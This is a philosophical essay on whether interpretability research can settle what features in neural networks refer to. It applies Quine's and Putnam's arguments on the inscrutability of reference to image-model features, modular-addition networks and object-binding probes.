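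Features for parts of animals can cause the same confusion because they can look like Quine's rabbit parts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) lists the five features most closely associated with rabbits in DINOv2, an image model trained without text. They include separate features for ears, body, face and paws. Unlike Quine's rabbit parts, each of these is for one kind of part, so a photograph with the ears hidden would test the ear feature. A smaller question is whether the ear feature stands for rabbit ears in general or only attached ones, and a photograph of a severed ear would help answer it.

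### A blank picture and a spilled bottle of pills

Recordings are misleading when two things usually appear in the same photographs, and interventions can often separate them. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which combine a network for pictures with a language model. They gave each model a completely white picture, turned up one feature at every position in a layer of the picture network, and asked the model what it saw. The photographs that most activated one feature had led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." When they turned up that feature on a white picture, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The label probably included the bird only because birds sit on branches.

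Among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, more than 40 per cent of the labels named an animal instead of the background when the researchers highlighted the active regions of the photographs. When they covered everything outside those regions, fewer than 8 per cent did.

However, the white-picture method gave worse labels overall. In one test, an image generator made pictures from each label, and the researchers checked how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Chance would give 50 per cent. For Gemma 3, the rate was 67.5 per cent with labels from the white picture and 79.1 per cent with labels from highlighted photographs. It rose to 83.8 per cent when the researchers turned the feature up while the model processed the highlighted photographs.

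A feature can also be most active somewhere other than the part of the picture that causes it to fire, so a cat feature could be most active on the sofa. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They traced the activation to some spilled pills and found that the feature fired only when the picture also contained a frowning face. To check their tracing method, they started with a blank picture and restored patches of the original one at a time. The features recovered faster when they restored the patches their method had picked out first than when they started with the most active ones. In one late layer, about 14 of the first 100 features were most active somewhere other than their cause.

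In one intervention, the researcher trains a probe for a property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no such probe can find the property. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argued that this method cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from content that merely accompanies it. If almost every cat in the data has fur, removing "cat" may also remove much of "fur". Adding photographs of foxes and hairless cats would help separate the two.

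No choice of photographs can distinguish a feature that stands for cats from one that stands for undetached cat parts. To get a prediction from either reading, the researcher must also assume something, such as that turning up a feature makes the model draw whatever the feature stands for. The model should then draw a cat if the feature stands for cats, and an undetached cat part if it stands for undetached cat parts. A drawing of a severed paw fulfils neither prediction, but any drawing of a cat fulfils both, because it also shows undetached cat parts.

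The smiley experiment also doesn't rule out that the feature stands for "cat face", since the model had only a face to copy. One could test this by giving the model a drawing of a four-legged animal and turning up the cat feature. If the tail and paws also become more like a cat's, the feature doesn't stand just for cat faces. But that result would also fit the rival interpretation, because the new tail and paws are attached to the animal.

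A verbal answer doesn't settle what the feature refers to any better than a drawing does. If a model says that it sees "a cat" when its cat feature is turned up, the feature has some connection with the English word "cat", but the rival can apply his reading to that word as well. *Concept Alignment* (2024), which presents Quine's argument to AI researchers, makes a related point: taking part in a language game with someone doesn't guarantee access to the concepts they have in mind.

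Interventions could at least repeat Evans's white-legged rabbit test inside a model. The researcher turns up the cat feature and a "white" feature together and asks the model for a drawing. If the cat feature stood for undetached cat parts of any size, a black cat with one white paw would satisfy both features, and the model should sometimes draw one. If it draws only cats that are white all over, that rules out small parts but not large ones, which was also the result when the evidence was what speakers say.

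### What the feature's causes have in common

A theory of content explains what makes a state stand for one thing and not another, so it might settle what the cat feature represents where the experiments can't. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* gives the example of a representation that stands for cats instead of dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have mostly tested these theories on mistakes, such as when a fox at dusk activates a cat feature.

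In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske based content on information. On his definition, a signal carries the information that a cat is present only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability of a cat is 1. The feature in the table would not carry that information, since a fifth of its firings occur without a cat. Dretske answered that a state gets its content while the system is learning and can misrepresent things afterwards. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning in a person. Training a network usually ends at a known time, when engineers stop changing the connection strengths. But Fodor also pointed out that if someone had shown the system a fox at dusk while it was learning, the fox would have activated the state then too.

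Neither version of the definition favours cats over their undetached parts, because given any signal, a cat is exactly as likely to be present as an undetached cat part. Dretske also had a rule that, of the many pieces of information a signal carries, we should choose the most specific. A signal that a cat is present also carries the information that an animal is present, so the rule selects "cat" over "animal". But the presence of a cat and the presence of an undetached cat part imply each other, so neither is more specific.

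Fodor's own theory, from the late 1980s, asks which causes depend on others. Foxes at dusk activate the cat feature only because cats do. If cats stopped activating it, foxes would stop too, but cats would still activate it if foxes stopped. The feature therefore stands for cats, and its response to foxes is a mistake. Researchers could test this on two copies of a network by training one to ignore foxes at dusk and the other to ignore cats. The experiment is possible, though the results might be hard to interpret because retraining changes many connections at once. Researchers could not train a third copy to ignore undetached cat parts and still respond to cats, because any photograph of a cat also shows undetached cat parts. Fodor saw that his theory could not rule out Quine's rival interpretations, so he turned to how words combine in sentences like "Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear."

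A causal theory, taken literally, might even favour the rival interpretation. The light that reached the camera came from one side of the cat during perhaps a hundredth of a second, so a part of the cat and a brief stage of it seem to be more direct causes of the image than the whole animal.

A good reply is that a cause should explain all the feature's firings, not just one. In one photograph the light came from a tail and in another from a left ear, and the feature fired both times. "Because there was a left ear" covers too few cases, while "because there was a cat" covers them all. Philosophers call this requirement proportionality. It rules out left ears and tails, but "because there was an undetached cat part" also covers every case. Someone may still prefer "cat" because cats are a more natural kind of thing than undetached cat parts, but that is an extra principle about reference and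 doesn't follow from facts about causes.

A causal theory sometimes has trouble deciding how far back in the causal chain to look for what a feature refers to. *Archetypal SAE* describes a feature in DINOv2 that picks out the shadows of dogs. The dog causes the shadow, and the shadow causes the activation. A photograph of a dog on a cloudy day can show which of the two the feature depends on, because a dog can be present without a shadow. The same kind of test can't separate a cat from its attached parts, because they are present whenever the cat is.

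### What training rewards

In other theories, what a state represents depends on why the system has it. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a signal stands for the condition that had to hold for its users to do what natural selection favoured them for. A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark moving thing, including a rolling pellet. But snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing was food, so the signal in the frog's brain stands for food and is wrong when a pellet triggers it.

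In a network, training takes the place of natural selection. After each photograph, the training method calculates an error *L* from the probability *p* that the network gave to the correct label, and changes each connection strength *w* slightly to reduce it:

*L = −log p(label | photograph)*

*w → w − η ∂L/∂w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. A cat feature develops because it lowers *L*. Suppose one engineer believes she is training a detector of cats, and another believes he is training a detector of undetached cat parts. They use the same photographs and labels, so every *L* is the same and every connection changes by the same amount. If the feature lowered the error because the photographs contained cats, it also did so because they contained undetached cat parts. The same problem arises for Calvo Garzón's foxes, which catch as many rabbits by chasing 99 per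 cent rabbit parts as they would by chasing rabbits.

The feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less directly connected to cats, because the model's original training rewarded it for predicting the next word of a text. On Millikan's approach, the feature might stand for cats, the word "cat", or a way people write about cats.

A different training task could exclude more rival interpretations. Engineers often train networks to draw a box around each animal in a photograph, and the error goes up if the box contains only an ear. Success then depends on the outline of the whole cat, so the box cannot be for just any part. But a part that makes up 99 per cent of the cat needs nearly the same box. The rival can also say that the network has to enclose the whole that the part belongs to, much as he said that speakers look at the whole rabbit before they call one of its parts white. He would find it harder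 to explain tasks that involve telling one cat from another.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply theories of this kind to AI systems. They argue that content depends on a system's relations to things outside it, and that philosophers have tied their theories of those relations too closely to human beings. Their main example is an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, which gives a customer a credit score of 550. She asks what makes the number a judgement about her credit. The bank shows her the network, which doesn't answer her question, and then explains that the program was trained on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same program might have estimated people's political views instead.

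This is a good answer for the program's output. The number is about credit because of the assessors' scores, just as an image network's answer "cat" is about cats because people labelled the photographs. But Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Nobody labelled that neuron or the cat feature during training, so a feature's content has to come less directly, perhaps through what it contributes to the output.

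If it does, the cat feature stands for whatever the labellers' word "cat" refers to. This rules out some strange possibilities, such as a network whose cat feature stands for cat stages although everyone who labelled its photographs was talking about cats. It does not answer the rival, who makes the same claim about the labellers' word as about the feature. Cappelen and Dever rely partly on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone fixes a word's reference by applying it to a sample and others pass the word on. But pointing at a sample is as ambiguous here as it was for Quine's linguist.

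They also suggest choosing between theories of content by how much knowledge each would give the people who interpret the system. This criterion gives us a good reason not to interpret SmartCredit's output as being about the weather, but it doesn't help us choose between cats and their undetached parts, because anyone who learns that one is present can immediately work out that the other is too.

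### Looking for "part" and "undetached"

Researchers who can see inside a model might try a more direct test, proposed in discussions of AI alignment. The phrase "undetached cat part" combines the ideas of a part and of being undetached, and a model may have an internal variable for each. When the cat feature is active, the researchers check whether those variables are active too. If they are not, the feature probably stands for cats rather than undetached cat parts.

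The check would reveal a real difference in how models work. One model might respond the same way to a paw on a cat and a paw on a table, while another has a state that distinguishes them. Tarng and colleagues' eye feature needs a face around the eye, but it may not distinguish attached eyes from detached ones. A small circle outside a face is just a circle, not a drawing of a detached eye, and the feature may ignore it for that reason. A sentence about a glass eye in a jar would better test whether the feature requires an eye to be attached.

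The check can give the wrong answer about reference in either direction. If the "part" and "undetached" features are inactive, the cat feature may still stand for undetached cat parts, just as a simple symbol could stand for rabbit parts. If the "part" feature is active, it may be responding to a paw hanging over the edge of a shelf in the photograph, which can happen whatever the cat feature stands for.

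The two extra features also need interpreting. A researcher who labels one of them "undetached" has presumably seen it fire for paws on cats but not for paws on tables. That evidence also fits "belonging to a whole animal" or "belonging to a 99 per cent part of one". She could look for more features to interpret these, but those would need labels too. Her best defence is that all the labels have to work together, so the rival risks contradicting himself with each new feature. Hookway's repair became very complicated for this reason. A rival who changes all the labels by one rule, as the perverse translator of English does, has less trouble staying consistent.

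As a fallback, the same proposal lets us treat "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit part" as synonymous if nothing in a system's normal surroundings could ever distinguish them. This works well for whole sentences, but it doesn't work for words that refer to things, because a cat and its tail are different things. A feature that only indicates whether a cat is present may have no more content than a sentence like "there is a cat". If so, anyone who uses the feature to predict what a model will do can call it "cat" and ignore the rival interpretation.

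Unusual circumstances might distinguish the two readings. Suppose surgeons could remove a cat's tail but keep the tail alive, with its nerves still linked to the cat by radio. People might disagree about whether the tail was still attached. If the cat feature fired for a photograph of the tail alone, the rival could claim that the feature had stood for undetached parts all along, and that this tail counted as one. The linguist could reply that the model had extended the feature to a new kind of case.

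## A fully understood network that adds numbers

A defender of internal evidence could explain these results by saying that researchers understand little of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a very large model, beyond some individual features. The fact that would decide between cats and undetached cat parts may be somewhere they haven't looked. This defence doesn't work for a few small networks, because researchers have worked out nearly everything that happens in them between input and output. The best known of these adds numbers modulo a prime.

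Adding modulo 7 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7. For example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers from 0 to 6 go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, where three hours after eleven is two.

### Waves inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The numbers entered the network in the same form as the words in Elman's network, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

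According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

1. It turns each number *x* into the waves cos(*wx*) and sin(*wx*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It does this for a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. Each frequency places the 113 numbers around a circle in a different order.
2. It combines the waves for *a* and *b* into waves for their sum, using the rule cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and a similar rule for the sine.
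3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), added up over all the frequencies, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998. When there are several frequencies, a wrong answer that scores high at one usually scores low at another.

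Nanda and colleagues checked this account with recordings and interventions. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for every possible answer to every sum, and cosines at just five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) account for 95 per cent of the variation in them. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the network's error, and removing everything except the five cut it by 70 per cent. The last step uses ten directions in the middle layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

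### Clocks and pizzas

Later research has corrected parts of this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods. One is the method described above, which they called the Clock. The other, the Pizza, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

Averaging has a weakness that is easy to see on a real clock face. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the two pairs have different sums. A network that uses averages should therefore be less certain about numbers that are nearly opposite. The formulas for the scores show this difference:

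*Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))*

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network in which attention, the step that moves information between tokens, was constant. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

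*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had listed the middle layer's outputs for every possible input to show that it doubles an angle, but had not explained how it does this. The later paper tries to explain how.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They grouped the units of each network by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both types of network, the first layer of these units arranged the inputs in the same flat disc. This was true even of a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that receive the two numbers side by side arrange them on a torus, the surface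 of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the cosine formula as the standard account. Its networks get between 0.976 and 0.990 on a test from Zhong and colleagues, whose own Clock got 0.85 and Pizza 0.17. These results don't clearly favor the Clock. The test uses only the score that a network gives to the correct answer, and a network with a torus should also do well on it because its activity hardly depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

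*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group.

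These disagreements are about vehicles, and researchers can settle them with more recordings and better tests. All the accounts include the claims that the network uses waves at certain frequencies and that its scores are highest at *a* + *b*. The rival reading of what the network's numbers refer to requires only these two claims.

### Reading 2 as 6

Suppose a network of this kind adds modulo 7 and has a feature of frequency 1. Its inputs are seven tokens, which we write as "0" to "6", and everyone assumes that "2" refers to the number 2. A rival claims that each token *x* refers to 3*x*, modulo 7.

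| Token | "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rival reading | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature, cos(2π*x*/7) | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The network's answer "2 + 4 = 6" now means that 6 + 5 = 4. This is also true, since 11 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Every other sum stays true because 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*).

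The feature has a different frequency on the rival reading. If *y* = 3*x*, then *x* = 5*y*, because 5 × 3 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1. The feature cos(2π*x*/7) is therefore cos(2π·5*y*/7), a wave of frequency 5 in the rival's numbers. (Its cosine is the same as that of frequency 2, since 5 + 2 = 7, and Nanda and colleagues plot only the lower frequency of each such pair.)

The rest of the computation still works. The rule for combining waves holds at every frequency, so the network still gets from waves for two numbers to waves for their sum. If *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′ are the rival's numbers, the score for an answer is

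*cos(2π·5(a′ + b′ − c′)/7)*

and this is highest when *c*′ = *a*′ + *b*′. The Pizza's extra factor changes in the same way.

Interventions don't show which interpretation is correct either. In Nanda and colleagues' network, reading *x* as 3*x* turns the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 33, 26, 24, 14 and 55. Removing frequency 14 under their interpretation is the same change to the activations as removing frequency 33 under the rival one, so the error increases by the same amount.

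*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the units of a two-layer network end up spread evenly over all the frequencies except zero. We therefore can't appeal to a bias towards low frequencies to justify preferring the reading that gives the features the lowest ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why a unit ends up with one frequency and not another. The frequencies compete within each unit, and the winner depends on the unit's random starting values.

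Researchers use the rival's method too. To compare units with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers so that each unit has frequency 1. They treat this as a change of variables, and nobody thinks it changes what the network is doing.

Addition rules out most ways of assigning numbers to the tokens. For addition modulo 7, there are 5,040 ways to assign seven numbers to seven tokens, but only six keep every sum true. Once we choose a number for "1", the sum "1 + 1 = 2" determines the number for "2", "2 + 1 = 3" determines the number for "3", and so on. We can choose any number for "1" except 0, which would make every token refer to 0. For addition modulo 113, 112 assignments keep every sum true.

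### Adding "less than"

Suppose engineers also train the network to determine whether one number is less than another, treating 0 to 6 as ordinary numbers. It now outputs "yes" for "2 < 4". On the rival reading, this means that 6 is less than 5, which is false. The other unusual readings also fail, leaving only one of the six, because any rearrangement of the seven numbers changes their order.

Quine would reply that we have interpreted "<" without justification. The new task gave the network another symbol and a table of yes and no answers, and the rival can interpret the symbol to fit the table. The rival says that "<" means "comes earlier in the list 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4". Since 6 comes before 5 in this list, "2 < 4" is still true, and the other answers in the table also remain correct.

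The rival's list follows a rule. It starts at 0 and adds 3 each time, just as the ordinary list starts at 0 and adds 1. In both lists, the step is the number that "1" refers to.

If the rival can also reinterpret "+", all 5,040 assignments are available. For example, he can read every token as the next number up, so that "2 + 4 = 6" is about 3, 5 and 0. He then has to read "+" as "add the two numbers and subtract 1". This gives 3 + 5 − 1 = 7, which leaves 0 when divided by 7.

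### Three cats and a proof

The same thing is possible for words about ordinary objects. Imagine a world that contains only three cats, Ash, Bo and Cleo. Ash and Bo are black. Ash chases Bo, and Bo chases Cleo. The rival interpretation shifts what every name refers to by one cat, and then shifts what the predicates apply to in the same way.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
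| "Ash" | Ash | Bo |
| "Bo" | Bo | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ash |
| "is black" | Ash, Bo | Bo, Cleo |
| "chases" | Ash chasing Bo, Bo chasing Cleo | the pairs Bo–Cleo and Cleo–Ash |

"Ash is black" is true on the ordinary reading because Ash is one of the black cats. On the rival reading it is true because Bo is on the new list for "is black". "Cleo is black" is false on both readings.

To prove that this works for every sentence, let *p*(*x*) be the cat that the rival substitutes for the cat *x*. Each cat has exactly one substitute, and no two cats have the same one.

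1. Take a sentence that applies a predicate to a name, such as "Cleo is black". On the rival reading it is true if *p*(Cleo) is on the new list. The new list contains the substitutes for the cats on the old list and nothing else, so *p*(Cleo) is on it exactly when Cleo is on the old one. The same argument works for "chases", with pairs of cats.
2. "Ash is the same cat as Bo" is true on the rival reading if *p*(Ash) is *p*(Bo). Since different cats have different substitutes, this happens exactly when Ash is Bo.
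3. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts. If the parts keep their truth values, so does the whole sentence.
4. "Every cat is black" amounts to "Ash is black and Bo is black and Cleo is black", because every cat has a name. It amounts to the same on the rival reading, where the three names still cover all three cats. "Some cat is black" works the same way with "or".

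Every sentence is built in these ways, so it keeps its truth value. When some things have no name, the proof uses descriptions instead. A thing fits a description on the ordinary reading exactly when its substitute fits that description on the rival reading.

Step 2 makes this rival more flexible than the one who read "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". He doesn't have to adjust the apparatus of individuation, because "same", "other" and "two" keep their ordinary meanings. But he must reinterpret the predicates as well as the names. If he reinterpreted only the names, "Bo is black" would mean that Cleo is black, which is false.

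### Everything except Harry

Quine called a mapping like *p* a proxy function, and he allowed the substitutes to be completely different kinds of things from the originals. The lecture handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019) explains one of his examples with the sentence "Harry is tall". The function maps each thing to the universe minus that thing. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything that consists of the universe minus one tall thing, so the sentence is still true.

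Hilary Putnam gave a similar argument in 1981, in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He also showed how to choose the substitutes so that each sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Donald Davidson accepted that there were many such schemes but thought the choice between them was harmless.

Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, argues that the rival's translations don't fit speakers' behaviour as well as Quine claimed. His example comes from Robert Kirk. Let *f* map London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. The rival then translates "London is foggy" as "The thing that *f* assigns to London is assigned by *f* to a foggy place", which is about Everest. Suppose someone sees fog in London but becomes convinced that Everest doesn't exist. She will still agree that London is foggy, but she will reject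 the translation because she thinks its subject doesn't exist. The translation also entails that something is *f* of London, which nobody infers from "London is foggy".

This is a good objection to Quine's claim that all evidence about reference is evidence about how to translate sentences, but it is less effective against the conclusion that reference is inscrutable. As Reynolds acknowledges, the extra inferences would appear even if *f* mapped everything to itself, which would leave every referent unchanged. They come from the complicated wording of the translation. The objection also doesn't help with the adding network, because nobody asks the network whether it accepts the rival's long description of its tokens, and its activations are the same whichever description researchers choose.

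### Seven teaspoons

An older objection by the mathematician Max Newman explains why structure does so little to determine reference. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we learn from physics only the structure of the world, meaning the pattern of relations between things, and not what the things or relations are. Newman replied in 1928 that if any relation at all will do, knowing the structure means knowing hardly more than how many things there are.

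Suppose we number seven teaspoons from 0 to 6 in any order, and define the "sum" of two spoons as the spoon whose number is the sum of theirs, modulo 7. The spoons then have exactly the structure of addition modulo 7. Their physical properties and arrangement don't matter, as long as there are seven of them.

Russell accepted the objection. It also applies to the claim that the network's tokens must refer to numbers because the features are arranged like numbers. If all we know is that the tokens refer to things related in *some* way that matches the features, they could refer to seven teaspoons. The objection also applies to the tables of distances that Laakso and Cottrell compared, because any collection of the right number of things has some relation with the same pattern as the distances.

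Newman's objection doesn't make research on the network trivial, because Nanda and colleagues described particular relations, such as positions on a circle and the strengths of connections, rather than claiming only that some relation between activations has the structure of addition. They could have looked for circles and found none. The objection is a problem for claims about what the network represents, because we have no independent way of saying which relations matter for that.

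Quine's proxy functions depend on the same freedom to treat any list of things as a possible meaning for a predicate and any list of pairs as a relation. The main replies to Quine and Putnam are attempts to remove this freedom.

### Is causation just more theory?

One reply is that causes determine what a name refers to. "Ash" refers to Ash because people gave that cat the name, and Bo played no part in the naming. Michael Devitt and Robert Kirk both raised objections of this kind.

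Putnam answered that the causal theory of reference is just more theory. The proof applies to the sentence "A name refers to the thing that caused people to use it" as much as to "Ash is black". The sentence can stay true under the rival interpretation, where "Ash" refers to Bo, if "refers" and "caused" are reinterpreted along with everything else.

Devitt and David Lewis objected that this misunderstands the theory, which requires an actual causal link between the name and the cat. Reinterpreting a sentence about causal links so that it comes out true doesn't create such a link. Similarly, a bridge stands because its steel is strong, and reinterpreting the word "steel" wouldn't weaken it.

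Reynolds makes a different objection, that Putnam's answer might help someone who already believes reference is inscrutable defend the thesis, but gives nobody else a reason to believe it. An argument meant to persuade us has to start from things we already accept, and we don't accept that the reinterpreted theory is as good as the original.

I think Devitt and Lewis are right that causation is a constraint.

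But the rival can also be defended without reinterpreting "caused". The cat Ash caused people to use the name "Ash", and Ash's substitute is Bo, so the name is also linked to Bo through Ash. This indirect link exists in the actual world too. To say that reference is the direct link and not the indirect one, we need some reason for preferring simple relations to contrived ones.

Causation also does little to determine what the adding network's features refer to, because the number 2 doesn't cause anything. A causal theorist would have to look at what the engineers who prepared the sums meant by "2".

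### Natural properties

Lewis supplied the missing reason in the 1980s. He held that some properties, such as having a certain electric charge, mark real similarities between things, while others, such as being either a teaspoon or a Tuesday, group things arbitrarily. He called the first kind natural. In his view, natural properties are better candidates for what a word refers to, so the correct interpretation is the one that best combines fitting what speakers say with assigning natural referents to their words.

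This rules out many of the rival interpretations. "Is black" should refer to a colour, not to being the next cat along from a black one, because the direct causal link is more natural than the roundabout one. In the network with the extra task, "<" should refer to the ordinary order of the numbers, not their order in the list 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4.

Preferring natural meanings doesn't help us choose between the two readings if the network only adds. If we read the token for each number *x* as referring to 3*x*, "+" still refers to addition modulo 7, so no symbol has an unnatural meaning. The readings differ only in which number each token refers to. The token "2" refers to 2 on one reading and 6 on the other, and 6 is no less natural than 2.

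Simplicity does not clearly favour the ordinary reading. "*x* refers to *x*" is shorter than "*x* refers to 3*x*", but this is because the engineers wrote the tokens as numerals, which the network never receives. The rival reading can also give a simpler description of a feature. For example, a feature of frequency 3 modulo 7 has frequency 1 when we read *x* as 3*x*. In Nanda and colleagues' network, choosing the reading that gives the simplest description of a feature would produce inconsistent results, because a different reading would be simplest for each of the five frequencies.

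How simple a theory is depends on its vocabulary, since we can make any theory short by inventing a word that means everything the theory says. Lewis therefore measured simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines whether that is enough to fix what words refer to. Any consistent theory in a standard formal language has an interpretation on which its words refer only to numbers and collections of numbers, and all its sentences are true. Being a cat is so far removed from fundamental physics that a definition of "cat" in the basic language might be enormously long, and a definition in arithmetic might be shorter. Williams discusses "Pythagorean worlds", where the arithmetical interpretation would count as the best one and people who talked about cats would be referring to numbers.

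One could reply that being a cat is natural in its own right, however long its definition in terms of physics. This is plausible, but then physics alone no longer determines which properties are natural, and we need another way to identify the natural large-scale ones.

Williams also says that arguments for inscrutability arise for theories on which words get their reference from the best overall interpretation of a language, not for every theory of meaning. The permutation proof shows that the truth of sentences doesn't determine reference, which is a problem only for someone who thinks nothing else could determine it.

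### Why explanations need natural properties

Lewis's principle raises the question of why reference should favour natural properties. Williams has since developed an answer, which he defends in *Reply to Critics* (2021). On his account, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons. People form general beliefs to explain what they observe, and a good explanation needs properties that can explain things. If we interpret someone's concept of red as standing for a bizarre collection of things, her beliefs become poor explanations of what she has seen. That interpretation is wrong because it makes her less responsive to reasons.

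Imogen Dickie objected with a story about Sally, who sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact, an unseen demon is hitting the balls with a tennis racquet whenever it likes. Being red explains nothing in Sally's world, so interpreting her as thinking about red seems to make her no more reasonable than a bizarre interpretation would. Yet she is surely thinking about the ball in front of her.

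Williams replies that a good explanation need not be true. Sally reasoned well from misleading evidence, and her belief was justified because it was the best explanation available to her. He must therefore hold that red remains the right sort of property for explanations even in a world where it explains nothing. He defends this by calling the demon's world abnormal, even for the people who live in it. The reply is consistent, but it depends on a disputed view about what justifies beliefs.

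Williams's account gives a reason to prefer cats to more distant rivals such as cherries. It gives much less reason to prefer cats to undetached cat parts, because "there is a cat" and "there is an undetached cat part" explain a purring noise about equally well. Williams could say that "undetached cat part" adds a detail the explanation doesn't need, but this gives cats only a slight advantage.

Williams also thinks that what a creature believes depends partly on its inner workings. He denies that a creature would share Sally's beliefs if it behaved like her and had the same conscious experiences but took its responses from a gigantic look-up table. During training, the adding network goes from memorising sums, much as a look-up table stores them, to computing them. Someone with Williams's view might therefore take its inner workings as evidence about whether it represents numbers at all.

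Suppose we treat the network as a reasoner that has seen 30 per cent of the sums and worked out the rest. If we swap 2 and 6 in our reading and leave the other numbers alone, the network looks unreasonable, because "+" then stands for a strange operation that no sensible person would infer from a few thousand examples. That is a good reason to reject such readings. But it doesn't rule out the reading that takes *x* as 3*x*. On that reading, the examples are still correct sums and the network infers ordinary addition modulo 113 from them, so it is exactly as reasonable as on the ordinary reading.

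## Networks that tell one object from another and count

The network that adds numbers never counts anything. Counting matters because Quine conceded that numerals and the word "same" would distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts if the linguist already knew what those words meant. But a rival linguist translates those words differently too, so she can't rely on them. A researcher who studies a network may be in a better position, because she can look for the mechanism that tells whether two things are the same object instead of translating a word for "same".

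### Two patches of one deer

Many image networks are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into small squares, or patches, and compute a separate list of activations for each patch at every layer. Most patches show only a piece of something, so a network of this kind can group things into objects only by relating patches to one another. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for such a relation. They cut each photograph into 1,369 patches and trained probes to classify pairs of patches as belonging to the same object or to different ones. If *x* and *y* are the activations for two patches, their best probe computes

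*p = σ(xᵀWy + b)*

The term *xᵀWy* multiplies each activation for one patch by each activation for the other, weights the products and adds them up. The function *σ* turns the result into a probability.

| Network | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | give matching outputs for altered views of one photograph | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | name the main object | 84.2% |
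| CLIP | match photographs with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | fill in missing patches | 76.3% |

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. With DINOv2-Large, the trained probe made about a third as many errors. A simpler rule, which counted two patches as the same object whenever their activations were close enough, was right 77.2 per cent of the time, so the trained probe was not just finding patches with similar activations.

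Li and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which computes *w·x + w·y + b*. It did much worse, and they took this as a sign of how the network encodes the relation. But no probe of this form can correctly classify every pair of patches as belonging to the same object or to different ones, whatever the network. If *a₁* and *a₂* are patches on one deer and *b₁* and *b₂* are patches on another, the scores for the pairs (*a₁*, *a₂*) and (*b₁*, *b₂*) have the same sum as the scores for (*a₁*, *b₁*) and (*a₂*, *b₂*), because the same four patches contribute to both sums. The probe therefore can't give positive scores to the first two pairs and negative scores to the last two.

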